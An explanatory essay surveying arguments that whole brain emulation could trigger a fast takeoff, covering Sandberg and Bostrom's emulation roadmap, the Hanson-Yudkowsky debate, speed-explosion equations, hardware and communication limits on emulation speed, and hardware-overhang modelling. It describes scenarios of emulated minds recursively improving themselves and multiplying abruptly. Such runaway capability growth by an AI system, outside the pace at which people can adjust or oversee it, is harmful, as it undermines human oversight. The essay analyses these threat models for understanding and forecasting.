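# Fast takeoff from brain emulation: would better hardware turn a working method into an intelligence explosion?

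## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into a computer. Engineers would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the record, and run it on a powerful enough computer. The resulting emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a "bot" or "em", would remember, reason and behave much as the original person did. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Since the late 1980s, a small group of computer scientists, economists and philosophers has debated what would happen if somebody did, especially whether the first success would lead within months to minds far more capable than ours.

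Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process behind them. Suppose a brain's state x changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is a function of that state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also f, apart from how the states are labelled.

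No program could pass a strict version of this test for long, because the brain very probably contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test. The model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

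Brain emulation rests on the hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding it. A complete list of the parts and connections, plus the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, would be enough, even if nobody could explain why a patch of cortex is laid out as it is.

### The three technologies

The first step in emulating a brain is to scan it. Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the consensus was that a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. In 2008, only electron microscopy could trace the connections between neurons that finely. The approach Sandberg and Bostrom thought most practical destroys the brain, because it cuts preserved tissue into thin slices.

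The next technology is modelling, which Sandberg and Bostrom call translation. Software has to follow each cell through the stack of images, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other), identify each cell's type and estimate how strongly it responds. Neuroscientists have to supply the equations for how such cells behave and change, which even a good map of the wiring doesn't provide. Biologists published the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed electrical measurements of those neurons.

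The last requirement is hardware with enough memory to hold the model and enough processing power to run it, plus a little extra for a simulated body and surroundings. How much is needed depends on how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running it in real time (one second of thought per second of clock time) would take 10^18 operations per second if simple spiking neurons suffice, 10^22 if the model must follow electrical states inside each cell, and 10^25 if it must follow the chemistry as well. The workshop's consensus on the necessary detail covered that whole range, so a computer that could run one mind at the most detailed level could run ten million at the least detailed.

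Validation, which tests whether an emulation behaves as the original brain would, runs alongside all three. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the work to fall into two phases. In the first, researchers settle how much detail matters and develop their methods on small pieces of tissue. The second begins when they have an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model, and the main job from then on is scaling up from simple animals to people. The argument for a fast takeoff starts at the end of the second phase, with a working human emulation.

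### The premises

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes many years. An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing growth in capability, in which improved minds make further improvements. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the predicted outcome as machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the humans who made them. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates his argument that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one better than any that humans could design, and so better than itself. Its successor can then do the same.

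Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds become faster without becoming cleverer, and so shorten the time to the next gain in speed. Either could happen without the other. The distinction matters for emulations because a faithful copy is at first exactly as clever as the person whose brain was scanned, so early gains have to come from running emulations faster and making more of them.

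No single author gives the whole argument in one place. Put together from several, it runs:

1. Researchers learn how to make a working human emulation.
2. An emulation is software, so its owners can copy it and, given the hardware, run it faster than real time.
3. Hardware is already plentiful when the method works, or is still improving quickly.
4. Very fast or very numerous emulations can do research, including the kind of research that produced them.
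5. That research makes emulations cheaper to run, faster or more able, which increases the amount of research they can do.
6. So capability rises abruptly.

The claim about copying is the most secure. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would be cheap, because the contents of one memory can be copied directly into another. The claim that emulations would run faster than real time is less certain, because it depends on how much spare hardware there is. The economist James Miller, in a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), thought the first emulation would probably run very slowly, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. An emulation that slow would not speed up research.

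Emulations could do research almost by definition, provided the person emulated was a good researcher and the work doesn't depend on slow experiments. The weak point is the step from the fifth line to the sixth. Emulations could do research that improves emulations, and those improvements could add to the research, but the whole process could still take forty years. For an abrupt rise, each round of improvement has to arrive sooner than the last, or at least bring a larger gain. The first five lines don't guarantee this, so the step needs numerical estimates of how quickly the improvements arrive and how large they are.

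In the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, devoted to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, one participant used an analogy to explain why emulation might arrive in a jump when most technologies improve bit by bit. If an advanced civilisation had left its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby, our lock-picking tools might improve gradually for years without giving us any nanotechnology, until one small improvement opened the door. Emulation would similarly take a finished design from evolution. Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing some of its principles, so partial knowledge could be useful earlier, which would make the jump smaller.

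### Three mechanisms that people run together

The claim that better hardware would make emulations cause an intelligence explosion can mean three different things. One involves hardware overhang, which is the existing computing power beyond what one human-level mind needs. Suppose that when the first emulation works, the world's computers could run 1,000 of them in real time. Whoever controls those computers could run 1,000 copies, or 100 copies at ten times human speed, as soon as they have loaded the software. This produces a single jump that requires no further research and ends when the computers are full.

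Suppose the 1,000 emulations work on their own software and find a way to run a mind on a tenth of the computing power. The same machines can then run 10,000 minds without any new chips, and those 10,000 can look for the next efficiency gain. This loop can repeat on fixed hardware, but the returns to software research limit it, meaning how much further efficiency each additional unit of effort brings.

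Finally, chipmakers may double the world's computing power, with or without the emulations' help. That would allow 20,000 minds to run instead of 10,000, or the same 10,000 to think twice as fast. If the emulations design the chips, this is also a feedback loop, but each cycle depends on factories, power supplies and deliveries.

The effects of the three mechanisms can add up, but each mechanism can fail for a different reason. Evidence that chip progress is slowing counts against the last mechanism but not against the software loop. Evidence that the savings in software run out early doesn't count against an overhang. Even a large overhang shows only that there would be a big first step, not that a second would follow.

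### From 1985 to 2010

Solomonoff was writing about designed machines, not brain emulations, and the mechanism he described works through new hardware. In his time the price of computing halved about every four years. He supposed that this pace depends on the number of computer scientists, so the halving time would fall to two years once artificial scientists matched the human community in capacity. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. In his equations, the size of the community reaches infinity after a finite time, about eleven years if spending is ten million dollars a year. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold over the eleven years. This ancestor of the fast-takeoff argument therefore describes a takeoff that is rather slow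 compared with one lasting days to months.

The idea of copying brains has a separate origin. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the first careful technical analysis to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle, who thought a full map of the connections in a human-sized brain was only a few decades away. At about the same time, the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children*, which describes a surgeon replacing a patient's neurons with software one by one. Hanson published the first study of the economics in 1994 and concluded that copyable minds would greatly change the economy and the size of the population.

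The 2007 workshop deliberately left such social consequences aside, and the 2008 report contains no takeoff argument as such. But later versions of the argument rely on the report's observation that how suddenly emulation arrives depends on which technology matures last. If computing power matures last, emulations of increasingly complex animals appear first, which gives society some warning. If scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling matures last, enough computing power already exists by then, and small projects could move quickly from simple brains to complex ones. Proponents of a fast takeoff cite this second case. Sandberg and Bostrom's best guess in 2008 was closer to the first, because they thought the most likely constraints were raw computing power and money for large scanning facilities.

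The argument about takeoff itself developed over two days on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. On 22 November 2008 Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement), describing a scenario in which rival projects stay close together and a faster-growing world economy absorbs the gains. Carl Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", which models a project that has its own emulations improve the software while its hardware stays fixed. In "Billion Dollar Bots", also posted that day, Miller expected the first emulation to cost so much that everyone would see cheap ones coming years in advance.

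Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, joined in the comments and posted "Surprised by Brains" on the 23rd. In the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky declined to call Hanson's scenario an intelligence explosion because emulations are "just people in silicon instead of carbon". But Hanson had assumed that engineers would find savings of several orders of magnitude in the emulation software. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could do that without driving the emulations mad would also know enough to make them cleverer, which would bring the scenario closer to an intelligence explosion. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably carry far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would come from leaving things out. They were disagreeing about whether one can improve a mind one doesn't understand, a question that arises because emulation copies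 a brain without requiring anyone to understand how it works.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed a claim they found in Solomonoff, Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge that human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades of cheap computing power. The paper's best-known point is that the later the software comes, the larger the overhang of spare hardware will be. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk, Sandberg (2010) treats emulation mainly as the gentler prospect. If hardware is what holds emulation back, there will be little spare computing power when it first works, and early growth can go no faster than the supply of computers. The fast scenario depends on an exception Sandberg then makes, that neuroscience might be the bottleneck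 instead, in which case an overhang would build up for emulations too.

### The main objection

Scanning a brain and validating the emulation are physical work that takes months or years, however fast the computers are. Critics conclude that a process with these steps cannot finish in days or weeks.

How much this matters depends on whether the delay comes before the takeoff or during it. Suppose the first scan takes two years and testing takes another. If the project can then copy the file, those three years postpone the takeoff without slowing it, because further copies require no new scan. But suppose every change to the software requires six months of watching for slow mental deterioration before anyone builds on it. Five rounds of improvement then take two and a half years, unless the testers can run the emulation faster than real time, for example by fitting six months of its life into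 a week.

In Hanson's 2008 post, projects try one shortcut after another while "checking to see that their bot stayed sane", so the development loop includes some validation. Regulatory approval and public acceptance take further months or years, but they come after the emulation works and delay its sale. A project that uses its emulations internally for research doesn't have to wait for either.

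## How much faster could an emulated mind run on better hardware?

An emulation that experiences six months in a week runs at about 26 times real time. At that speed, a project could shorten its tests, and its emulated researchers could fit decades of thought into a couple of years. In a speed explosion, those researchers would also design faster chips, move onto them, and finish the next design sooner.

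### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky gave a very short version of the argument in a 1996 web essay, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once the researchers are themselves programs, the years that count are subjective ones, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two years by the clock. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

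2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2^n) years have passed, and at four years the speed is infinite. The first doubling takes two years, and after three and a half years the researchers are only eight times faster than when they began, so nearly all the gain comes in the last few months.

Fast hardware from the start could turn a four-year process into a fast takeoff. If the first emulations already run at 100 times real time, every interval shrinks a hundredfold and the whole series takes about two weeks.

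Chalmers also considers a version in which each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, so that both intelligence and speed would exceed every finite level within the same four years. He accepts that physics would limit this at some point, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near that limit. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete.

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff's 1985 paper, but the equations there describe a growing number of machine researchers, not faster ones. Solomonoff wrote

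dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where c is the size of the research community (the human one counts as 1), x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending, and A is a constant that fixes the normal pace of progress. His eleven years to infinity shrink to 4.6 if one year's spending, at starting prices, would buy a machine community as large as the human one, and stretch to 21.5 at a hundredth of that spending. So a runaway curve doesn't require any individual mind to speed up. It does require that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, whereas Yudkowsky's version requires that a given mind can go on getting faster.

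Yudkowsky also put his argument to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list. Hanson (1996) objected there that computing power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for his claim that computing power doubles every two *subjective* years.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, went some way towards supplying one. Human chip engineers have always lived one subjective year per calendar year, so the historical record fits both hypotheses equally well: that chips improve with calendar time, and that they improve with time spent thinking and experimenting. He preferred the latter because it matches what we know about causes. He then imagined everyone on Earth, including the chipmakers' customers and investors, running on the chips that their own factories produce. If y is the subjective time that has passed and speed grows as e^y, then

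dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite when the clock time t reaches the constant C.

To get this result, he had to assume that robots and sensors speed up along with the minds, that chip technology hasn't reached physical limits, and that brains are parallel enough to run faster on chips that add more processors rather than faster ones. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it to illustrate strong feedback. In the comments, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it leaves out things that even simple growth models include.

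Inside such a civilisation, chips would seem to improve at the familiar rate while the outside world appeared to slow down. Only an outside observer would see an explosion. Even a long stall in chip technology would look short from outside. If engineers running at 64 times real time needed ten years of their own time to get past an obstacle, the stall would last about eight weeks in the outside world.

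### Work that faster thought cannot shorten

This holds only while physical labor, instruments and factories speed up as much as minds do. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the time needed to build the computers as an example of a bottleneck that could end a speed explosion.

Suppose that 10% of a two-year chip cycle is physical work, such as etching wafers and installing machines, and the rest is thought. The cycle then takes 1.8/s + 0.2 years at speed s, so it can't be shorter than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, however large s is. The table shows how many years pass before chips reach a given speed, assuming different physical shares.

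| Speed of chips and minds | Human researchers only | No physical work | 10% physical | 50% physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4× | 4 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 32× | 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,024× | 20 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 12.0 |

If any share of the work is physical, speed no longer reaches infinity, and its growth settles into an ordinary exponential. With a 10% physical share, growth is still extremely fast, since five doublings a year multiply speed by 32. At 50%, growth is only twice as fast as the human pace, however fast the engineers think. The 10% figure is illustrative, and a chip generation that needs a new factory would have a much larger physical share.

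To emulated researchers running at 1,000 times real time, a 0.2-year wait for the next chip would feel like 200 years. They would presumably pause themselves or work on something else, but running faster would no longer make the chip arrive sooner.

### What it takes to run one emulation

The series also assumes that better hardware makes a given mind faster. Knowing what a mind would need to run at human speed helps show how much faster.

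A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Suppose a model divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, lets each synapse strengthen or weaken over fractions of a second, and advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each synapse then requires about 80,000 operations per second and each neuron about 3.5 million. The total is 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the synapses account for 98% of it.

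Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, is a convenient unit for measuring the hardware an emulation needs. Its highest advertised speeds are for dense matrix multiplication, which is of little use here because the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. It performs about 6.7 × 10^13 general arithmetic operations per second, so a naive count gives roughly 200,000 chips per emulation.

Several corrections follow, and they pull in different directions.

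- **Memory traffic.** A simple program reads every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second in all. Chips spend most of their time waiting for data, and the count rises to somewhere between 400,000 and a million.
- **Plasticity.** The model so far can't form lasting memories. Adding long-term changes in synapses roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory.
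- **Event-driven simulation.** Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of those synapse updates do nothing. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. In principle this cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold. In practice the saving on the whole simulation is perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the signals land at scattered places in memory and the neurons themselves still need updating at every step.
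- **Lower precision.** Using shorter numbers wherever accuracy allows doubles the arithmetic speed again and saves some memory.

After all this, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but they wouldn't have enough memory. The state of all the synapses, including the data needed for learning, fills about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding it all would take roughly 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce this to 20,000 or even 10,000, though nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after such pruning.

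At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 to 40,000 chips cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if the emulation does five hours of thinking per hour at the middle estimate of $40,000, each hour of its work costs $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior human researcher.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives general figures that bracket this estimate. A digital neuron with its synapses takes up 1 to 100 kilobytes and needs 1 to 10 million operations per second. Storing 86 billion neurons would therefore take the memory of about 1,000 to 100,000 H100s. The width of that range reflects how little anyone knows about how much detail an emulation needs. If it had to follow the brain's chemistry, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10^25 operations per second, the arithmetic alone would require about 150 billion H100s.

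### Why more chips buy copies more easily than speed

If one emulation runs on 20,000 chips, buying 20,000 more lets its owner run a second one straight away, because the two minds need no more contact than two colleagues do. Using the extra chips to make one mind twice as fast is much harder, because its neurons constantly influence one another and the chips have to stay synchronized.

An emulation running in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps has 100 microseconds per step to update every neuron, send signals to other chips and wait for the slowest message. At N times real time, it has 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for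 the updates. The maximum speed is therefore somewhere near five times real time, at which six months of an emulation's life take about five weeks instead of one.

Spreading the same brain over 200,000 chips would cut the time for arithmetic to about one microsecond per step, at ten times the price, but messages would have to reach ten times as many chips. Running at 100 times real time would require finishing each step in one microsecond. A single round trip across the network takes about that long, which would leave no time for computation. Faster chips don't remove this limit unless the connections between them also respond faster.

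Amdahl's law is the general form of the problem. If a fraction f of a task can be divided among n processors, the task runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster than on one. When f is 0.9, no number of processors gives more than a tenfold gain, the same limit as in the chip cycle with 10% physical work. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that extra processors can often handle a larger problem in the same time, even when they can't finish the original one sooner. For a designed AI, the larger problem might be a bigger mind with more working memory. A faithful emulation has a fixed size, so the extra processors would mostly be used to run more emulations.

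The ceiling depends partly on how the program is written. Signals in a real brain take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so a program that keeps neighbouring neurons on the same chip could let far-apart chips exchange messages less often than every step. This would relax the communication limit, perhaps by a factor of ten, but would not reduce the 11 microseconds of arithmetic.

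### What existing simulations manage

No simulation of a whole human brain has run at close to five times real-time speed. The largest is still the one in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), which ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. People often quote a speed of 1/120 of real time, which is for the highest firing rate.

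This was also a much easier task than emulation. The neurons were simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the wiring was a statistical estimate from MRI scans of one of the researchers. The model had no signal delays and no learning. Its cortical neurons received about 1,000 connections each, while real ones may have as many as 10,000. Each step covered a full millisecond of simulated time and took at least 65 milliseconds to compute. By the calculation above, an emulation running at five times real time would have 20 microseconds per step, over 3,000 times less. Newer chips would close part of that gap, but the ceiling of five times real time looks more like a target for excellent engineering than a speed anyone could reach today.

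As expected, the bottleneck is memory and communication rather than computation, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same project. The paper adds that no technology of the time could run a realistic model of nearly the whole brain faster than real time. Schons also attributes the slowness to the connections between the chips.

Recent work has reached its highest speeds on small pieces of brain. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to simulate one standard model, which includes every neuron and synapse beneath a square millimetre of cortex, around 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. By 2023, a single consumer graphics card ran it at almost four times real-time speed, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for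 one task) reached 20 times. Ordinary processors need longer just to pass messages between machines than the FPGA cluster needs for the whole simulation.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that falls between the two extremes. It ran on 32 graphics chips and represents 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, each by a one-millimetre patch.

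| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Speed against real time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex | about 100,000 | 35 FPGAs | 20 times faster | Senk and colleagues |
| Patch of cortex | about 100,000 | 1 graphics card | 3.7 times faster | Senk and colleagues |
| 32 macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 32 graphics chips | 15 times slower | Golosio and colleagues |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 times slower | Lu and colleagues |

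The models and programs differ too much to show a clean trend, but the small model is fast largely because it fits on very little hardware. A human brain has about 170,000 times as many synapses as the patch. At 35 FPGAs per patch, it would need about six million FPGAs, and the signals would have much further to travel. The patch is also easier to simulate because its connection strengths never change. This lets some of the programs save a great deal of memory by regenerating the connections from random numbers whenever they need them, whereas an emulation that learns has to store each synapse separately.

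Golosio and colleagues point out that the human-scale simulation didn't store individual synapses either. Their own program does, and in their scaling tests each chip held about 2.5 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory. At that density a human brain would need about 67,000 chips, which agrees reasonably well with the estimate above of 40,000 larger chips. They expect their method to reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, but that projection doesn't cover speed.

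### Thousandfold and millionfold claims

Much larger speed-ups appear in the literature on emulation, and they usually start from the speed of signals. Signals travel at about 200 million metres per second in computers and roughly 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres, a ratio of two million.

But the ratio would carry over to thought only if the computer were about as small as a brain, which is some 15 centimetres long. In a computer 100 metres across, signals would have almost 700 times as far to travel, and the advantage would drop to a factor of about 3,000. That is an upper limit, because it leaves out the time needed to calculate and to route messages.

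Those other delays are severe. At a million times real time, a 0.1-millisecond step lasts a tenth of a nanosecond. In that time a signal travels two centimetres, and a processor running at two billion cycles per second doesn't complete one cycle, so no arrangement of present chips could run this kind of model that fast. At a thousand times real time, the step lasts 100 nanoseconds, about as long as one read from a computer's main memory. A machine that fast would probably need a separate circuit for each small group of neurons, with the data for their synapses stored right beside it, instead of chips that fetch their data from elsewhere. Such a machine would break no law of physics, but somebody would have to design this new kind of hardware and manufacture it in enormous quantity.

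If a simpler model could emulate a mind on a handful of chips, or in longer time steps, most of the communication problem would go away, and speeds far above five times real time would become plausible. The gain would then come from better emulation software rather than better hardware.

Without either advance, the doubling series stops after little more than two doublings. At five times real time, the chip cycle with 10% physical work takes 1.8/5 + 0.2 = 0.56 years, or just under seven months, instead of two years. That is a large acceleration, but any further chips would be used to run more emulations, not faster ones. The argument then depends on Solomonoff's assumption that more researchers bring proportionally faster progress.

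## How much spare hardware would there be when the first emulation works?

If extra chips mostly allow more emulations rather than faster ones, the size of the first jump depends on how many copies the owners can run on the day the software first works. That number depends on whether the hardware or the software was ready last. Progress is hardware-limited if affordable computing power arrives last, and software-limited if the computers are already good enough before anyone knows what to run on them. Shulman and Sandberg built their 2010 argument on this difference.

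### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will need something like the largest supercomputer of its day, because its makers will build it as soon as they can afford to. They won't be able to run a second until they get another machine of that size or prices halve.

Now suppose that computers reach the necessary size while researchers are still stuck. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, because people buy it for other reasons. If computing power is first good enough in year H, the software first works in a later year S, and the computing a project can afford doubles every D years, then the project can immediately run

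2^((S − H)/D)

copies. With a doubling time of two years, a ten-year wait for the software gives 32 copies, a twenty-year wait about 1,000, and a forty-year wait about a million.

The same formula describes the hardware-limited case. If the software had been ready all along, there would be one mind in year H, two minds two years later, and about 1,000 after twenty years. So late software doesn't lead to more minds by any given date. It makes them all appear at once, and society loses the twenty years in which it could have adjusted to a slowly growing number. (In practice the early starters would probably be ahead, since their machine minds would have spent those years working on better chips and software.)

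Shulman and Sandberg had reasons to think software might come very late. As *Why early singularities are softer* presents it, the claim they were answering was that processors would reach human level by 2040, human-level AI would follow within another 30 years, and an intelligence explosion would occur by 2070. They looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI and found only a weak link in many fields. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence.

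They suspected a serial bottleneck, a step that must wait for an earlier one, so adding workers doesn't shorten it. If each idea depends on the results of the last experiment, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. They made this judgment before the deep-learning boom, but the argument about overhang depends only on the possibility that the knowledge comes late.

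They concluded that someone optimistic about software should expect human-level AI to arrive early and start gradually, while a pessimist should expect it to arrive late and suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and smoothly.

If that is right, one way to make a takeoff gentler is to develop emulation sooner, while computing power is still scarce. Sandberg suggested doing this by working harder on scanning and on the neuroscience behind emulation. He also raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend of chips doubling in capacity every couple of years, but doubted that anybody would want to.

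### Which of the three technologies comes last?

Shulman and Sandberg were mostly discussing designed AI. Emulation requires scanning, modelling and computing hardware, and any of the three could be the last to be ready.

Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that if hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulated animals would give plenty of warning before the first human emulation. The economic effects may come later still. If the first human emulation needs a billion dollars' worth of computing, the price of computing has to fall a thousandfold before an emulation costs a million dollars. That takes ten doublings of computing per dollar, or another twenty years at one doubling every two years.

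Modelling is the worrying case because, as Sandberg (2014) points out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress in which most people had stopped watching the field. For example, biologists know the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and an ordinary computer has more than enough power to run it, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation. If somebody worked out the missing rules, existing hardware could run the emulation immediately. A human brain is different because nobody has scanned one in the necessary detail either.

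If scanning is the last technology to be developed, the models and computers will be ready before the first whole human brain is scanned. There should be some warning, since a plant that can scan a whole human brain would be hard to miss. But the first few scans would have to supply every emulation the computers could hold, so thousands of emulations might all be copies of a handful of people.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also argues that the order in which the three technologies arrive determines how much warning people would get. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* adds that the order could greatly affect the kind of society that follows, a question Hanson has discussed.

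### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg's 2014 paper puts rough numbers on these possibilities. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of outcomes. In each run, Sandberg's program does the following:

1. It draws the level of detail an emulation needs, from a distribution centred on detailed electrical modelling of neurons. This fixes the computing power required.
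2. It draws a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. It draws a future for computing prices, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. Hardware arrives when the budget can buy the required power.
4. It starts serious research on brain-scale scanning at a random time within the next 30 years. Scanning succeeds roughly ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years.
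5. It counts the neuroscience from the same starting date, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios this way. In 20% of them, the price curve flattened too soon for emulation ever to arrive. Half of the successful runs had an emulation by 2064, and only 2.4% had one before 2040.

He also tried a second set of price data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing power grows exponentially forever.

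| | S-curve, main data | S-curve, Nordhaus data | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | none |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | most |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | few |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | few |

Hardware comes last less often with the Nordhaus data, even though they are more pessimistic about hardware in the long run, because the shares cover only the runs that succeed. With pessimistic data, many runs in which hardware would have come last never produce an emulation, so they aren't counted. Across all runs, emulation arrives with enough hardware already available about a third of the time under either data set (43% of 80%, and 68% of 49%).

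Sandberg measures the hardware overhang as the number of emulations a million dollars would buy when the first one works. He chose that price because it is roughly where an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars buys between 0.001 and 1 emulations, since the project has just spent between a million and a billion dollars on a single one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be far higher. The most tightly clustered half of the scenarios have fewer than 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter have at least several billion, and the top tenth have at least 10^16, which is over a million for every person alive.

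These extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a breakthrough that comes after decades of falling computing prices. They also depend on price curves that are hard to believe. For the year 2100, the top 5% of the curves give at least 3 × 10^52 instructions per second for a dollar. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

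Energy is another problem. Conventional computers must use a minimum amount of energy whenever they erase a bit of information. Even if an emulation needed only 10^18 operations per second and erased one bit in each, 10^16 emulations at room temperature would use about 29 trillion watts, more than humanity's total energy consumption today. A computer that erased almost no bits could avoid this limit, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. Sandberg's model does not account for energy use.

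He doesn't know how much weight these scenarios deserve. He describes the model as largely a combination of probability distributions chosen in advance, "in this case the author's own guesses". The shares in the table are therefore based largely on guesses rather than measurements. They mainly show how easily the answer changes, since replacing one reasonable set of price data with another makes neuroscience the most common bottleneck instead of hardware.

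### Why the 2010 and 2014 arguments disagree about dates

The 2014 simulation seems to contradict Sandberg's 2010 argument that emulation would arrive early if hardware was the last piece needed. In the simulation, emulation tends to arrive late in that case, and sooner when the last piece is scanning or neuroscience.

Both results follow because emulation arrives on the later of two dates, H for hardware and S for everything else. If one date is fairly certain and the other could fall almost anywhere, a very late arrival will nearly always be due to the uncertain date being late.

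In 2010, Moore's law seemed to make H, the year hardware could first run an emulation, fairly predictable, while the missing insights might come at any time. Suppose H is 2040. If S, the year those insights arrive, is 2030, emulation still has to wait until 2040, and there is no spare hardware. If S is 2070, hardware will have doubled every two years for thirty years, enough to run about 33,000 copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg said that takeoff would be more gradual if emulation came early and sharper if it came late.

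The 2014 model makes hardware much less predictable. The computing power required varies by many orders of magnitude and the budget by a factor of 1,000, and in some runs the price curve only just reaches the target before it levels off. Scanning and neuroscience can't be delayed nearly as much, because Sandberg assumes that serious research starts within 30 years and eventually succeeds. Suppose scanning and neuroscience are ready in 2050. If enough hardware for one emulation is affordable by 2030, the first emulation arrives in 2050 with room for about 1,000 copies. If that hardware isn't affordable until 2090, the first emulation arrives then, with no room to spare. The exponential version of the model almost always produces this second kind of arrival, late but smooth, which Sandberg had found hard to defend in 2010.

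The 2010 argument also depends on hardware improving for as long as the software is missing. On an S-shaped curve, hardware prices eventually level off, and after that another decade of waiting for the software adds nothing to the overhang.

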